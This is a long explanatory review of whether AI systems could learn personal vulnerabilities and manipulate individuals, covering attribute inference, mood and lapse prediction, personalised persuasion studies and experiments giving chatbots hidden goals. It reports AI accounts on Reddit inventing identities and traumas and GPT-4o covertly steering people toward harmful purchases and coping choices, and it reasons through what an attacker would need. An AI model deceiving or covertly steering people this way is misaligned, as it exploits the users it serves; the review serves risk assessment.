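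A chatbot's manner affects how much it learns about a person. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how well users can guess what a chatbot might infer about them, cites evidence that people disclose more than they intend to chatbots that seem human or use persuasive techniques. In a 2024 experiment by Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz, 568 people chatted with a version of GPT-4, which then estimated their personality traits. Its estimates correlated 0.44 on average with the participants' own questionnaire answers when the researchers told it to draw out relevant information, but only 0.12 when it behaved like an ordinary assistant. A chatbot can therefore learn much more by asking questions, although a correlation of 0.44 still leaves about four fifths of the variation between people unexplained.

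### What ordinary text gives away

Language models can also work out things that people never state. Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight attributes, including location, income, age and relationship status. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three was right about 95% of the time. Human readers had worked out the correct answers from the same users' comments, so the test covered only attributes that a careful person could infer. It shows that software can do this work cheaply, but it doesn't measure how much a typical person's writing reveals.

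Researchers may be neglecting this risk. *Position* (2025), a survey of privacy research on language models, found that only 5.8% of published work concerned such indirect inference, and that much of it studied older technology. A newer test, *InferPriv* (2026), examines what an AI assistant's messages reveal about its user. Another model reads one outgoing message and gets three guesses at a private attribute behind it. Just repeating a practical request, such as a need for transport, doesn't count.

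Psychological attributes are harder to infer than demographic ones. When Peters and Matz had GPT models read the Facebook posts of 1,000 users, the models' personality estimates correlated only 0.29 with the users' own answers. In 2018 Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues used the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients to identify the 114 with depression in their medical records. Given one randomly chosen patient with depression and one without, their model scored the patient with depression higher 69% of the time (an AUC of 0.69), compared with 50% for guessing. Today's models read text far better than the software in that study, but they are still limited to what a person has written.

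### Reading mood from phones and watches

A phone or watch collects data even when its owner writes nothing, but these data are a weak guide to a stranger's mood. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026), Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues studied 245 people with depression who wore Apple Watches and reported their feelings five times a day during three eight-day periods. They trained models on 195 of the participants, then tested whether heart rate, movement, sleep and surrounding noise could show when the other 50 felt a given emotion at all. The AUC was 0.57 for sadness, 0.55 for stress and, no better than chance, 0.51 for happiness. For sadness, it rose to 0.71 when the test included only the answers "not at all" and "extremely", so the sensors seem to pick up extreme sadness somewhat better.

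Models fitted to an individual predict mood better than general models, though much of their advantage comes from capturing how sad each person usually is. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) followed 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Personalized models clearly beat general ones, but the best was only marginally more accurate than always guessing each patient's average mood.

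In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) tested how much phone data improved estimates of mood in 133 adults. Each person's average explained 40.2% of the variation in bad moods. A model that also used earlier mood reports and the phone's record of location, calls and screen use explained 45.2%. For good moods, the larger model did no better than the average. An attacker could estimate someone's average mood from a few honest answers, but phone data would add little information about when that person felt worse than usual.

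Some studies report much better results, identifying anxiety through phone sensing with more than 90% accuracy, according to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review. But the review also reports that the median sample in this field is about 60 people and that only 2% of studies checked their model on data from elsewhere. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* found that, in a mostly healthy sample, phone data only modestly improved predictions based on people's initial symptoms.

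Habits may be easier to detect than moods, because a regular habit can leave traces for weeks, while a bad mood that lasts an hour may leave none. *Identifying Substance Use and High-Risk Sexual Behavior*, a 2025 study of young people in sexual and gender minorities, found that phone data strongly predicted whether they reported using methamphetamine.

### Forecasting a craving or a lapse

Besides a diagnosis, the attacker needs to know when the person is vulnerable. Addiction researchers have worked on this problem because an app that could predict a lapse (a single return to drinking or drug use by someone trying to abstain) could offer help in time.

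The most optimistic result based on phone data comes from *Smartphone movement data can reliably predict smoking lapses and cravings* (2026). Abo-Tabik, Costen and Benn recorded the phone movements of 17 smokers for three and a half months. Before the smokers quit, their model predicted smoking in five-minute windows with 85% accuracy. After they quit, a model trained only on other smokers predicted lapses and cravings with an average AUC of 0.80. The average AUC for lapses alone, which only ten people reported, was 0.74.

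There are reasons to doubt these figures. The team shuffled the five-minute windows before splitting them into training and test data, so the 85% partly reflects testing the model on moments close to those it was trained on. The later results avoid that problem, but they count any craving report as a craving, even one with the lowest rating. People also have to pick up their phones to log a craving, so a motion sensor may be detecting that movement rather than the craving.

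A more intensive study had weaker results. *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses* (Leppin, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used data from 37 London smokers who answered questions every waking hour for the first ten days after quitting. Its models predicted lapses with a median AUC of 0.66 and cravings with a median AUC of 0.63, and accuracy ranged from excellent for some smokers to poor for others. Training a model on some of a smoker's own data did not consistently improve its predictions.

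Other passive signals have done little better. *Mobile Assessments of Mood, Cognition, Smartphone-Based Sensor Activity, and Variability in Craving* (Lauvsnes, 2023) reports that among 26 Norwegian patients, craving was linked to how much their phone's battery use varied. The study averaged each patient's data over several weeks, so it can suggest who craves more but not when cravings occur. *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery* (Wyant, Yu and Curtin, 2026) examined the call and text records of 144 people recovering from alcohol use disorder. Although participants had explained who their contacts were and whether they used to drink together, the records alone predicted a lapse the next day with an AUC of only 0.59. Questionnaires from the start of the study reached 0.69, and adding the phone records did not improve on that.

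Forecasts are much better when people regularly report how they feel. *Machine learning models for temporally precise lapse prediction in alcohol use disorder* (Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues) studied 151 people in Wisconsin who had stopped drinking one to eight weeks earlier. For up to three months, participants answered four short questionnaires a day about craving, stress, mood and any drinking. For people whose data had not been used to train the models, the AUC was 0.89 for predicting a lapse in the next week, 0.90 for the next day and 0.93 for the next hour.

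*Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same participants, reached 0.91 for predicting lapses the next day and 0.85 for a day two weeks away. Its predictions were worse for a person's first lapse during the study (0.78 to 0.79) and for participants who were Hispanic or not White, though there were only 20 of them.

These forecasts are impressive, but they depend on people who wanted help and cooperated. They are also less precise about timing than "the next hour" suggests. An hourly forecast based only on the number of earlier lapses had an AUC of 0.78, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing who tends to lapse. The researchers also excluded any hour without drinking that fell within 24 hours of a lapse. The model was therefore never tested on distinguishing the hour of a lapse from a safe hour earlier the same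 day, which an attacker choosing a moment would need to do.

### Why most of the alarms are false

Even a model with an AUC of 0.93 can be wrong nearly every time it flags a lapse. At the alarm threshold the researchers chose, the hourly model caught 86.4% of the hours with a lapse and correctly passed over 88.1% of the hours without one. But a lapse began in only about 0.4% of the hours, so false alarms far outnumbered the lapses it caught.

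Take 10,000 hours, of which 38 contain a lapse. The model flags 33 of those 38. It also wrongly flags 11.9% of the other 9,962 hours, or about 1,185. That makes 1,218 alarms, of which 33 are real, so about 97% of the alarms are false. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Sensitivity is the share of real lapses that the model catches, specificity is the share of safe periods that it passes over, and the base rate is how often lapses occur. Wyant and colleagues report how the result changes with the length of the forecast:

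| Forecast | Periods with a lapse | Lapses caught | Safe periods passed over | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 25.4% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| Next day | 7.7% | 83% | 85% | 30% |
| Next hour | 0.4% | 86% | 88% | 2.5% |

The model gets slightly better at telling lapses from safe periods as the forecast window shortens, but its alarms become far less reliable because a shorter window is less likely to contain a lapse. If the researchers set a stricter threshold so that 70% of the hourly alarms are real, the model catches only about a third of the lapses.

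False alarms matter little to an attacker who sends free messages to a million people and can waste nearly all of them. They matter more when there is only one target, because each badly timed message could make that person suspicious. An equally accurate model would produce an even larger share of false alarms when predicting suicide or violence, which are much rarer than a drink during early recovery.

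### A vulnerability is not a cue

An attacker could know that a man is likely to drink tonight without knowing what would make him do it. In the Wisconsin questionnaires, participants reported whether they had encountered risky "people, places, or things" and how intense the experience was, but the model received only the intensity rating. It could therefore forecast a lapse without any information about who or what had created the risk. Past drinking, which an attacker can't change, was among its strongest predictors.

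The other studies have the same gap. A model that infers a woman's age, diagnosis or methamphetamine habit may narrow down what could affect her, and some cues, such as a pipe, are common to many users. But which song reminds her of her brother depends on her own history. Researchers who studied personal drug cues found them mainly by asking people. A chatbot can ask too, and someone who confides in it for months may mention the song, the brother and the date he died. This is the most plausible way for an AI to learn a personal trigger, and it doesn't require unusual skill at prediction.

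Without such a disclosure, the system would have to experiment on her. Suppose a song lowers her mood by half the standard deviation of her normal variation in mood, and she honestly rates her mood each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the system would need about 63 ratings after the song and 63 after something neutral. If it instead used a sensor whose output had a correlation of only 0.3 with her mood, it would need about 700 readings after each. These figures are invented, but a sensor this weak would not be unusual in the mood studies.

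An algorithm could use fewer trials by dropping unpromising cues early and starting with those that worked on similar people, as the LessWrong author trevor proposes. But the trials may change her response. She may get used to the song or start to wonder why it keeps playing, and a drug cue that keeps appearing without the drug should lose some of its effect.

Experimenting with the harmful act itself is even harder, because it may never have happened before. Wyant and colleagues note that an ordinary model built for one person would need data on several of that person's lapses before it could learn to predict the next one. In *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025) partly solved this problem with models that also learn from days without a lapse, by treating each morning's answers as signs of an underlying state that changes from day to day.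 Among 148 of the Wisconsin participants, personal models with at least 30 days of a person's answers beat general models at all three forecasts tested. With 15 days of answers, general models were better at forecasting lapses over the next three or seven days.

A chatbot that asks someone every morning how they slept and what is worrying them could collect similar information, and might then learn when that person is at risk. To learn which cue raises the risk, it would still need to be told by the person, or to vary what it showed them and watch the result.

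### The leaked Facebook document

The best-known claim that a company already sells this kind of knowledge comes from *The Australian*, which reported in May 2017 on a leaked presentation that Facebook staff had prepared for one of Australia's four largest banks. The presentation covered 6.4 million high school students, university students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, it said that Facebook could monitor posts, photos and other activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure", and so identify when they needed a confidence boost. It also described a weekly pattern in which young people built confidence from Monday to Thursday and showed off their achievements at the weekend.

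Facebook first apologized and promised an investigation, then called the article misleading. The company said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data were anonymous and aggregated, that nobody had used them to target advertisements, and that the research had bypassed its normal review.

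Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, disputed that denial in her 2025 memoir *Careless People* and in testimony to the US Senate that April. She said the company had let advertisers reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt worthless or helpless. In her best-known example, a girl who deleted a selfie would see an advertisement for a beauty product. Meta, as the company is now called, said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

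Both sides agree that someone at Facebook analyzed young people's emotional expression for marketers. The public evidence doesn't show whether any advertiser timed an ad to one teenager's low mood. The weekly pattern fits Facebook's account, since it describes a population. But Wynn-Williams worked at the company, and the practice she describes would have been easy to build. The platform can record directly that someone deleted a selfie, so a system could react to the deletion without inferring anyone's mood.

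Nobody has published a test of whether Facebook's inferences were correct, and a sales presentation is weak evidence that they were. There is also no public evidence that teenagers bought more as a result. In 2021 Facebook stopped letting advertisers target under-18s by their interests or their activity on other sites. The change limited advertisers, but Facebook could still analyze its users itself.

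### What badly aimed advertisements prove

The LessWrong reader who objected to trevor's theory drew the opposite lesson from advertising. Companies have a strong financial reason to predict and influence what people buy, yet they keep showing people things they don't want. YouTube, the reader added, often fails to recommend anything worth watching. If these companies were secretly very good at manipulating individuals, they would be giving up a great deal of money by running public systems far worse than their hidden ones.

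trevor replied that most advertisers lack good data, and that the largest technology companies and intelligence agencies may have far better data. He also argued that companies may aim badly on purpose, because advertisements that seem to read people's minds frighten them away.

Both replies have some support. In 2019 Nico Neumann and colleagues tested audiences sold by data brokers and found that the brokers often got even people's sex wrong, so much of the advertising industry does work with poor information. A retailer has also disguised its targeting. In 2012 the journalist Charles Duhigg reported that the American chain Target had predicted which customers were pregnant from their purchases, and that it placed coupons for baby products next to offers for things like lawnmowers to avoid alarming them. But Target still used its predictions to send the coupons, whereas trevor's theory requires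 companies to give up most of the benefit of what they know.

His second reply also makes the theory hard to test. If accurate advertisements are evidence of the ability and inaccurate ones are evidence that companies are hiding it, no advertisement could count against the theory. The profit argument applies less to intelligence agencies, which don't sell advertisements, but their secrecy isn't evidence that they have the ability.

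Irrelevant advertisements are weak evidence that a platform knows little about a person, because purchases, like lapses, are rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 would buy a product after seeing an untargeted advertisement, and good targeting raises that to one in 100. Sales rise tenfold, yet 99 of every 100 people still see something they don't buy. Which advertisement appears also depends on who is paying to reach that person, so an irrelevant one may not reflect what the platform knows. Advertising is better evidence of how much a platform can control people's behavior than of how much it knows about them. Even with the tenfold improvement, someone trying to influence one particular person would have a 99% chance of failure.

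## Whether tailoring a message to one person adds to its effect

Facts about a person help an attacker only if a message that uses them works better than a generic one. The personalisation gain is the difference in effect between the two. Researchers have measured it mostly for political opinions, where it seems to be small. A generic AI-written message already has most of what makes a tailored one persuasive.

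### The comparison that measures the gain

To isolate the gain, the same model has to write for two randomly chosen groups, on the same topic and at the same length, and only one version may draw on facts about the recipient. Many studies instead compare a personalized AI message with a message from a human, or with no persuasive message at all. That mixes two effects:

personalized AI − human = (generic AI − human) + (personalized AI − generic AI)

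In a hypothetical example, a human's message moves readers by 5 points on a 100-point scale, a generic AI message by 8 and a personalized AI message by 8.5. A study that compared only the human's message with the personalized AI message would find a 3.5-point difference. That difference could be mistaken for the effect of personalization, which added only half a point.

AI can have a large effect even without tailoring. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, found that participants were more likely to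 be persuaded by an AI assistant than by an expert, even without personalisation. The paper recommends that such experiments always include an untailored assistant.

Not all studies isolate the effect of tailoring. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), every group that reads persuasive AI text gets a personalized version, and the control group reads neutral, untailored text. The design can show which model persuades best, but not what personalization adds.

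Comparing a matched message with a mismatched one can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because the mismatched message may work less well than an ordinary one. For example, an advertisement written for outgoing people may put shy people off.

### Personality advertising and Cambridge Analytica

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from three experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017, which reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They inferred people's personalities from the pages they had "liked". In the largest experiment, about 3.1 million women saw beauty advertisements written for either extraverts or introverts. Women who saw the version that matched their presumed personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other one. There were only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached.

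Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Matz's Facebook experiments were not truly randomized. Matz's team chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software selected who within that audience saw it, favouring people it predicted would respond, so the two versions may have reached different kinds of women. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but advertisers outside Facebook can't verify that.

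Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made far bolder claims. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said in 2016 that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The company had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, largely through a personality quiz app. Its executives later conceded that they had not used personality targeting in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator concluded, after examining the company's files, that its methods were mostly standard. The company misused people's data, but it never published a controlled test showing that its targeting changed anyone's vote.

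### Debates with GPT-4

Language models removed a practical obstacle, since they can write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 Americans, who debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued a side chosen at random and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. The results compare each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal facts:

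| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The famous 81.2% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with a human. The last two rows give the gain from personalization. Their ratio, 1.812 / 1.219, is about 1.487, so the six facts raised the odds by 48.7%. The article originally called this difference statistically significant (*p* = 0.04) and said that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026) that this rested on a calculation error. The correct *p*-value is 0.07, and the plausible range for the gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6%.

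The correction weakened the evidence only slightly, but the evidence was not strong to begin with. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. If half the people who debated the generic version ended up above a given level of agreement, the estimate implies that about 60% would do so after debating the personalized version. The true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 69%, so the study is consistent with either no gain from personalization or a large one.

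Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponent and GPT-4 without them. They suspect the facts changed which arguments GPT-4 chose. Human opponents given the same facts did no better than those without them, but had little time to use them.

### Larger experiments

A much larger study gives a far more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. They tried three ways of personalizing the conversation:

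- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the participant's own explanation of it.
- They trained models on past conversations together with those opinions and explanations, plus nine demographic and political facts.
- They had a second model use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. That is about a twentieth of the 8.5 points by which generic conversations moved people, and no method of personalisation in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Personalisation probably helped, but other changes helped much more. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive, added 2.29 points. Holding a conversation instead of showing people a 200-word message added about 3.

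An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), tested written political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographic attributes. The messages persuaded people, but no more than generic ones did, regardless of which attributes GPT-4 used or how many. This may be because the strongest case for a policy is the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, and so tailored its messages badly.

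Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading too much into this result. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), noting that they had tested one model with one style of instruction and that later models might do better.

*The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Matz et al., 2024), however, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than messages that weren't personalized. It reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about a newer review by Teeny and Matz, says the common theme of this research is that individualized messages succeed. This is consistent with the larger study, which also found a gain from personalization, though a very small one of 0.43 points.

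Advertising gives the clearest recent example of personalized content changing what people do. *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a trial by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar with more than 21,000 customers of an Indian online retailer. Personalized AI videos drew more clicks than a generic video, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of tailoring, and more than personalized images. The trial did not establish that the videos led to more completed sales. Customers lose nothing by clicking on a video, so the result gives little idea of whether personalization could get someone to do something that required a sacrifice.

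### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People in these studies knew they were being studied, except perhaps the retailer's customers. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich studied people who didn't know, by running AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

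According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, a model trained on past successful comments imitated the community's style. In every condition, the software produced 16 drafts, and a model picked the one to publish.

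Generic AI replies earned a delta 16.8% of the time, personalized ones 18.0%, style-matched ones 9.0%, and human comments 2.7%. The gap between humans and AI is large, but the human figure includes hasty comments, whereas the AI system chose among 16 drafts.

The personalisation gain is only 1.2 percentage points. The summary doesn't give an uncertainty range for this difference, but if each condition had about 160 posts, the range is roughly 7 points worse to 9 points better. A study would need about 16,000 posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points. The researchers had 478 in total after excluding posts that were later deleted, which made up more than half of the 1,061 they had replied to. If some kinds of replies made people more likely to delete their posts, the comparison could also be biased.

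The experiment had already finished when the public outcry began, although people often say the outcry stopped it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe it as "halted" in the abstract of *How Far Did They Go?*, but their chronology shows that the researchers contacted the community's moderators on 17 March 2025, after it ended. The moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected to the undisclosed AI, the invented identities and the profiling without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the draft paper was taken offline.

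With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed 1,532 of them. In about 43%, the AI claimed an identity or experience, such as a profession or a past trauma. About 75% cited outside sources, and 20% relied on an emotional reaction to make their case. The archive does not show which comments the software had personalized, so nobody can use it to check how much personalization added to their effect.

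It also doesn't show how often the AI used a poster's profile. Jaidka and Ahmed counted "identity targeting" in 46% of comments, but that category is broad. Their examples include a comment that mentions teenagers and another that mentions Europeans. The AI could have written both without knowing anything about the poster.

### Why the estimates differ

The four experiments that compare tailored and untailored political or social arguments look inconsistent at first:

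| Experiment | Facts used | Gain over the generic version | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with demographic and political facts | +0.43 points out of 100 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic attributes | None detected | — |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | +48.7% in the odds | −2.9% to +127.6% |
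| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Five inferred attributes | +1.2 percentage points | About −7 to +9 |

Much of the disagreement could be chance. Salvi's best estimate, a 48.7% rise in the odds, corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.22, with a range from −0.02 to 0.45. If opinions in the British study had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, its gain of 0.43 points would be a *d* of about 0.02, far below Salvi's best estimate but within the range. The most precise study found one of the smallest gains. The measured effects of nudges also shrank when researchers moved to larger trials.

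The conversations differed too. A chatbot without a profile can still learn about users from what they write, and the British participants exchanged up to ten turns with it. Even the "generic" version was therefore partly tailored by the end, which left less for a profile to add. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences in each of three stages, so information it had at the start may have helped more. Salvi's participants also argued for assigned sides they might not have believed in, and moving someone away from an assigned position may be easier than changing a real opinion.

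"Personalisation" covers very different kinds of information. In the Kellogg Insight article, Teeny argues that demographic facts may be too broad to help much and that more precise knowledge of someone's values and preferences should work better. This is plausible, but the British study gave models each person's own explanation of their opinion, which is quite precise, and the gain was still tiny.

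### The claim that personalized AI is 65% more persuasive

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, gave a much larger figure, writing that studies show personalized AI content to be 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or non-personalized AI. The Canadian magazine The Tyee republished the article as *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour*. Lachman names no study for the figure, but the most likely source is Salvi's experiment, in which personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

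The 64% figure is the odds result expressed as a probability, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It means that personalized GPT-4 came out ahead in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, where an even contest would give 50%. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 64% more persuasive.

The comparison with non-personalized AI is also wrong. By the same calculation, personalized GPT-4 would beat the generic version about 60% of the time, and the range again includes 50%. The journalists' mistake is partly understandable, because until its correction in September 2026 the article itself said that personalization gave GPT-4 a strong advantage over the generic version.

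Other versions contain different mistakes. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed* correctly gives the figure as "64% of the time" but applies it to comparisons with both humans and non-personalized AI. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot subtly reshaping your mind?* leaves out personalization and reports that AI is 65% more persuasive than humans. *Successive Training Stages*, a research paper, makes a similar error by citing the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. The announcement from Salvi's university, EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, correctly compares personalized GPT-4 with human opponents.

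### Eight weeks with a familiar assistant

Testing people in a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot could understate the effect a trusted assistant can have. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built assistant. Those who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their previous chatbot. After four weeks, one group's assistant began to argue quietly against the user's position on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

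Eight weeks of the hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinions by 0.36. Some of the difference comes from timing, because the researchers measured the second effect immediately after the conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and 40% of 0.36 would still be about four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

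The experiment doesn't measure how much personalisation adds, since every group had the same kind of personalised assistant. It does show that a hidden message is hard to deliver. Basic income never came up for 40% of the users in the hidden-persuasion group, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

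The LessWrong author trevor argued that weak techniques become powerful through repetition. This is only a limited test of that idea, because users had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned the subject. But an assistant that raises a subject more often is easier to notice.

### Tailoring to feelings

Hardly any of this research concerns emotional triggers, such as a person's fears or grief, which are hard to predict from their age or party. The experiments tailored messages to demographics, political opinions or personality. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), for example, adapts an AI's style to the user's personality and its arguments to their demographics and values. Kellogg Insight reports that most studies of personalized persuasion have targeted a single personality trait.

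In the closest test, *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk with a chatbot that argued against their opinions on everyday subjects. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received the person's heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had these signals. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers revealed the sensing, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

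These are large differences, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot received the signals together with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and in the comparison it had neither. The instructions may have changed how it argued regardless of what the sensors recorded. For instance, it asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68% of its replies instead of 92%. A better control would have given the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate, just as the smoking experiment had people imagine scripts from another smoker's life. The study also had only 24 participants, so the extra shift in opinion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07 points.

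The small gain from tailoring political messages may not predict the gain from tailoring emotional pressure. Political arguments seem to work mainly through information, and the same facts can persuade many people. A message about a dead brother means nothing to someone who never had a brother, so its effect could depend much more on knowing the recipient. In the research on craving and mood, however, personal cues did not consistently have stronger effects than generic ones.

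## Experiments with chatbots told to manipulate

Several teams have tested mild versions of an attack in which an AI hides its goal and steers a person toward something bad for them, unlike trials of political persuasion, where the AI usually argues openly for one side. They gave a chatbot a secret goal and measured its effect on the people who talked to it. Chatbots with a hidden goal often change what people say they would choose. Adding psychological tactics makes much less difference, and none of the experiments tested whether a chatbot can bring about a seriously harmful act.

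### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

The clearest test is in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 233 adults through the Chinese app WeChat and Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant dealt with either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. The situations were hypothetical, and the researchers wrote the imaginary user's question for each one in advance.

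Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one over the user's budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that would later exceed the budget. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the four options out of 10, talked with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

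The chatbot was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version was told to help the user. The second version was told to steer the user secretly toward one particular harmful option. It would earn 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and points, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research. All three received the participant's scores on a short personality test.

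| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim multiplied the odds of a harmful shift by about four for purchases and five for emotional problems. That is roughly 30 extra harmful shifts in every 100 decisions. (For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the effect size it reports fits the figures in the table.)

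These effects are large, but the measure counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, even if the person ended up no worse off. The statistical tests also treated each person's three decisions as if three different people had made them. With only about 39 people in each group, this makes the results look more certain than they are. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference. For example, 31.7% of purchase decisions moved toward the good option after a talk with the neutral chatbot, compared with 5.3% after a talk with the one that had a hidden aim.

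The list of tactics probably added little because the second chatbot was already instructed to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and likely weaknesses before each reply, and GPT-4o had no doubt learned a good deal about persuasion from its training text. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of adding a list of named strategies, which is much smaller than the effect of manipulation as a whole.

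The chatbot with the list also tended to use gentle methods. In the emotional problems, 46% of its replies used what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction, about 5% used guilt, and almost none used urgency. A chatbot with only a hidden aim might well produce the same friendly, slanted advice. Participants had nobody else to ask and no brand names to look up, so slanted advice may have been enough to sway them.

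The groups were too small to rule out some benefit from tactics. For purchases, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 11 points better, and even that range is too narrow because it treats every decision as independent.

Sabour and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful shifts in purchases, but the researchers examined many traits at once, and most of the other links were not statistically significant. An attacker would learn little from this about whom to target.

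### Policy, money and health in three countries

In a much larger test, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

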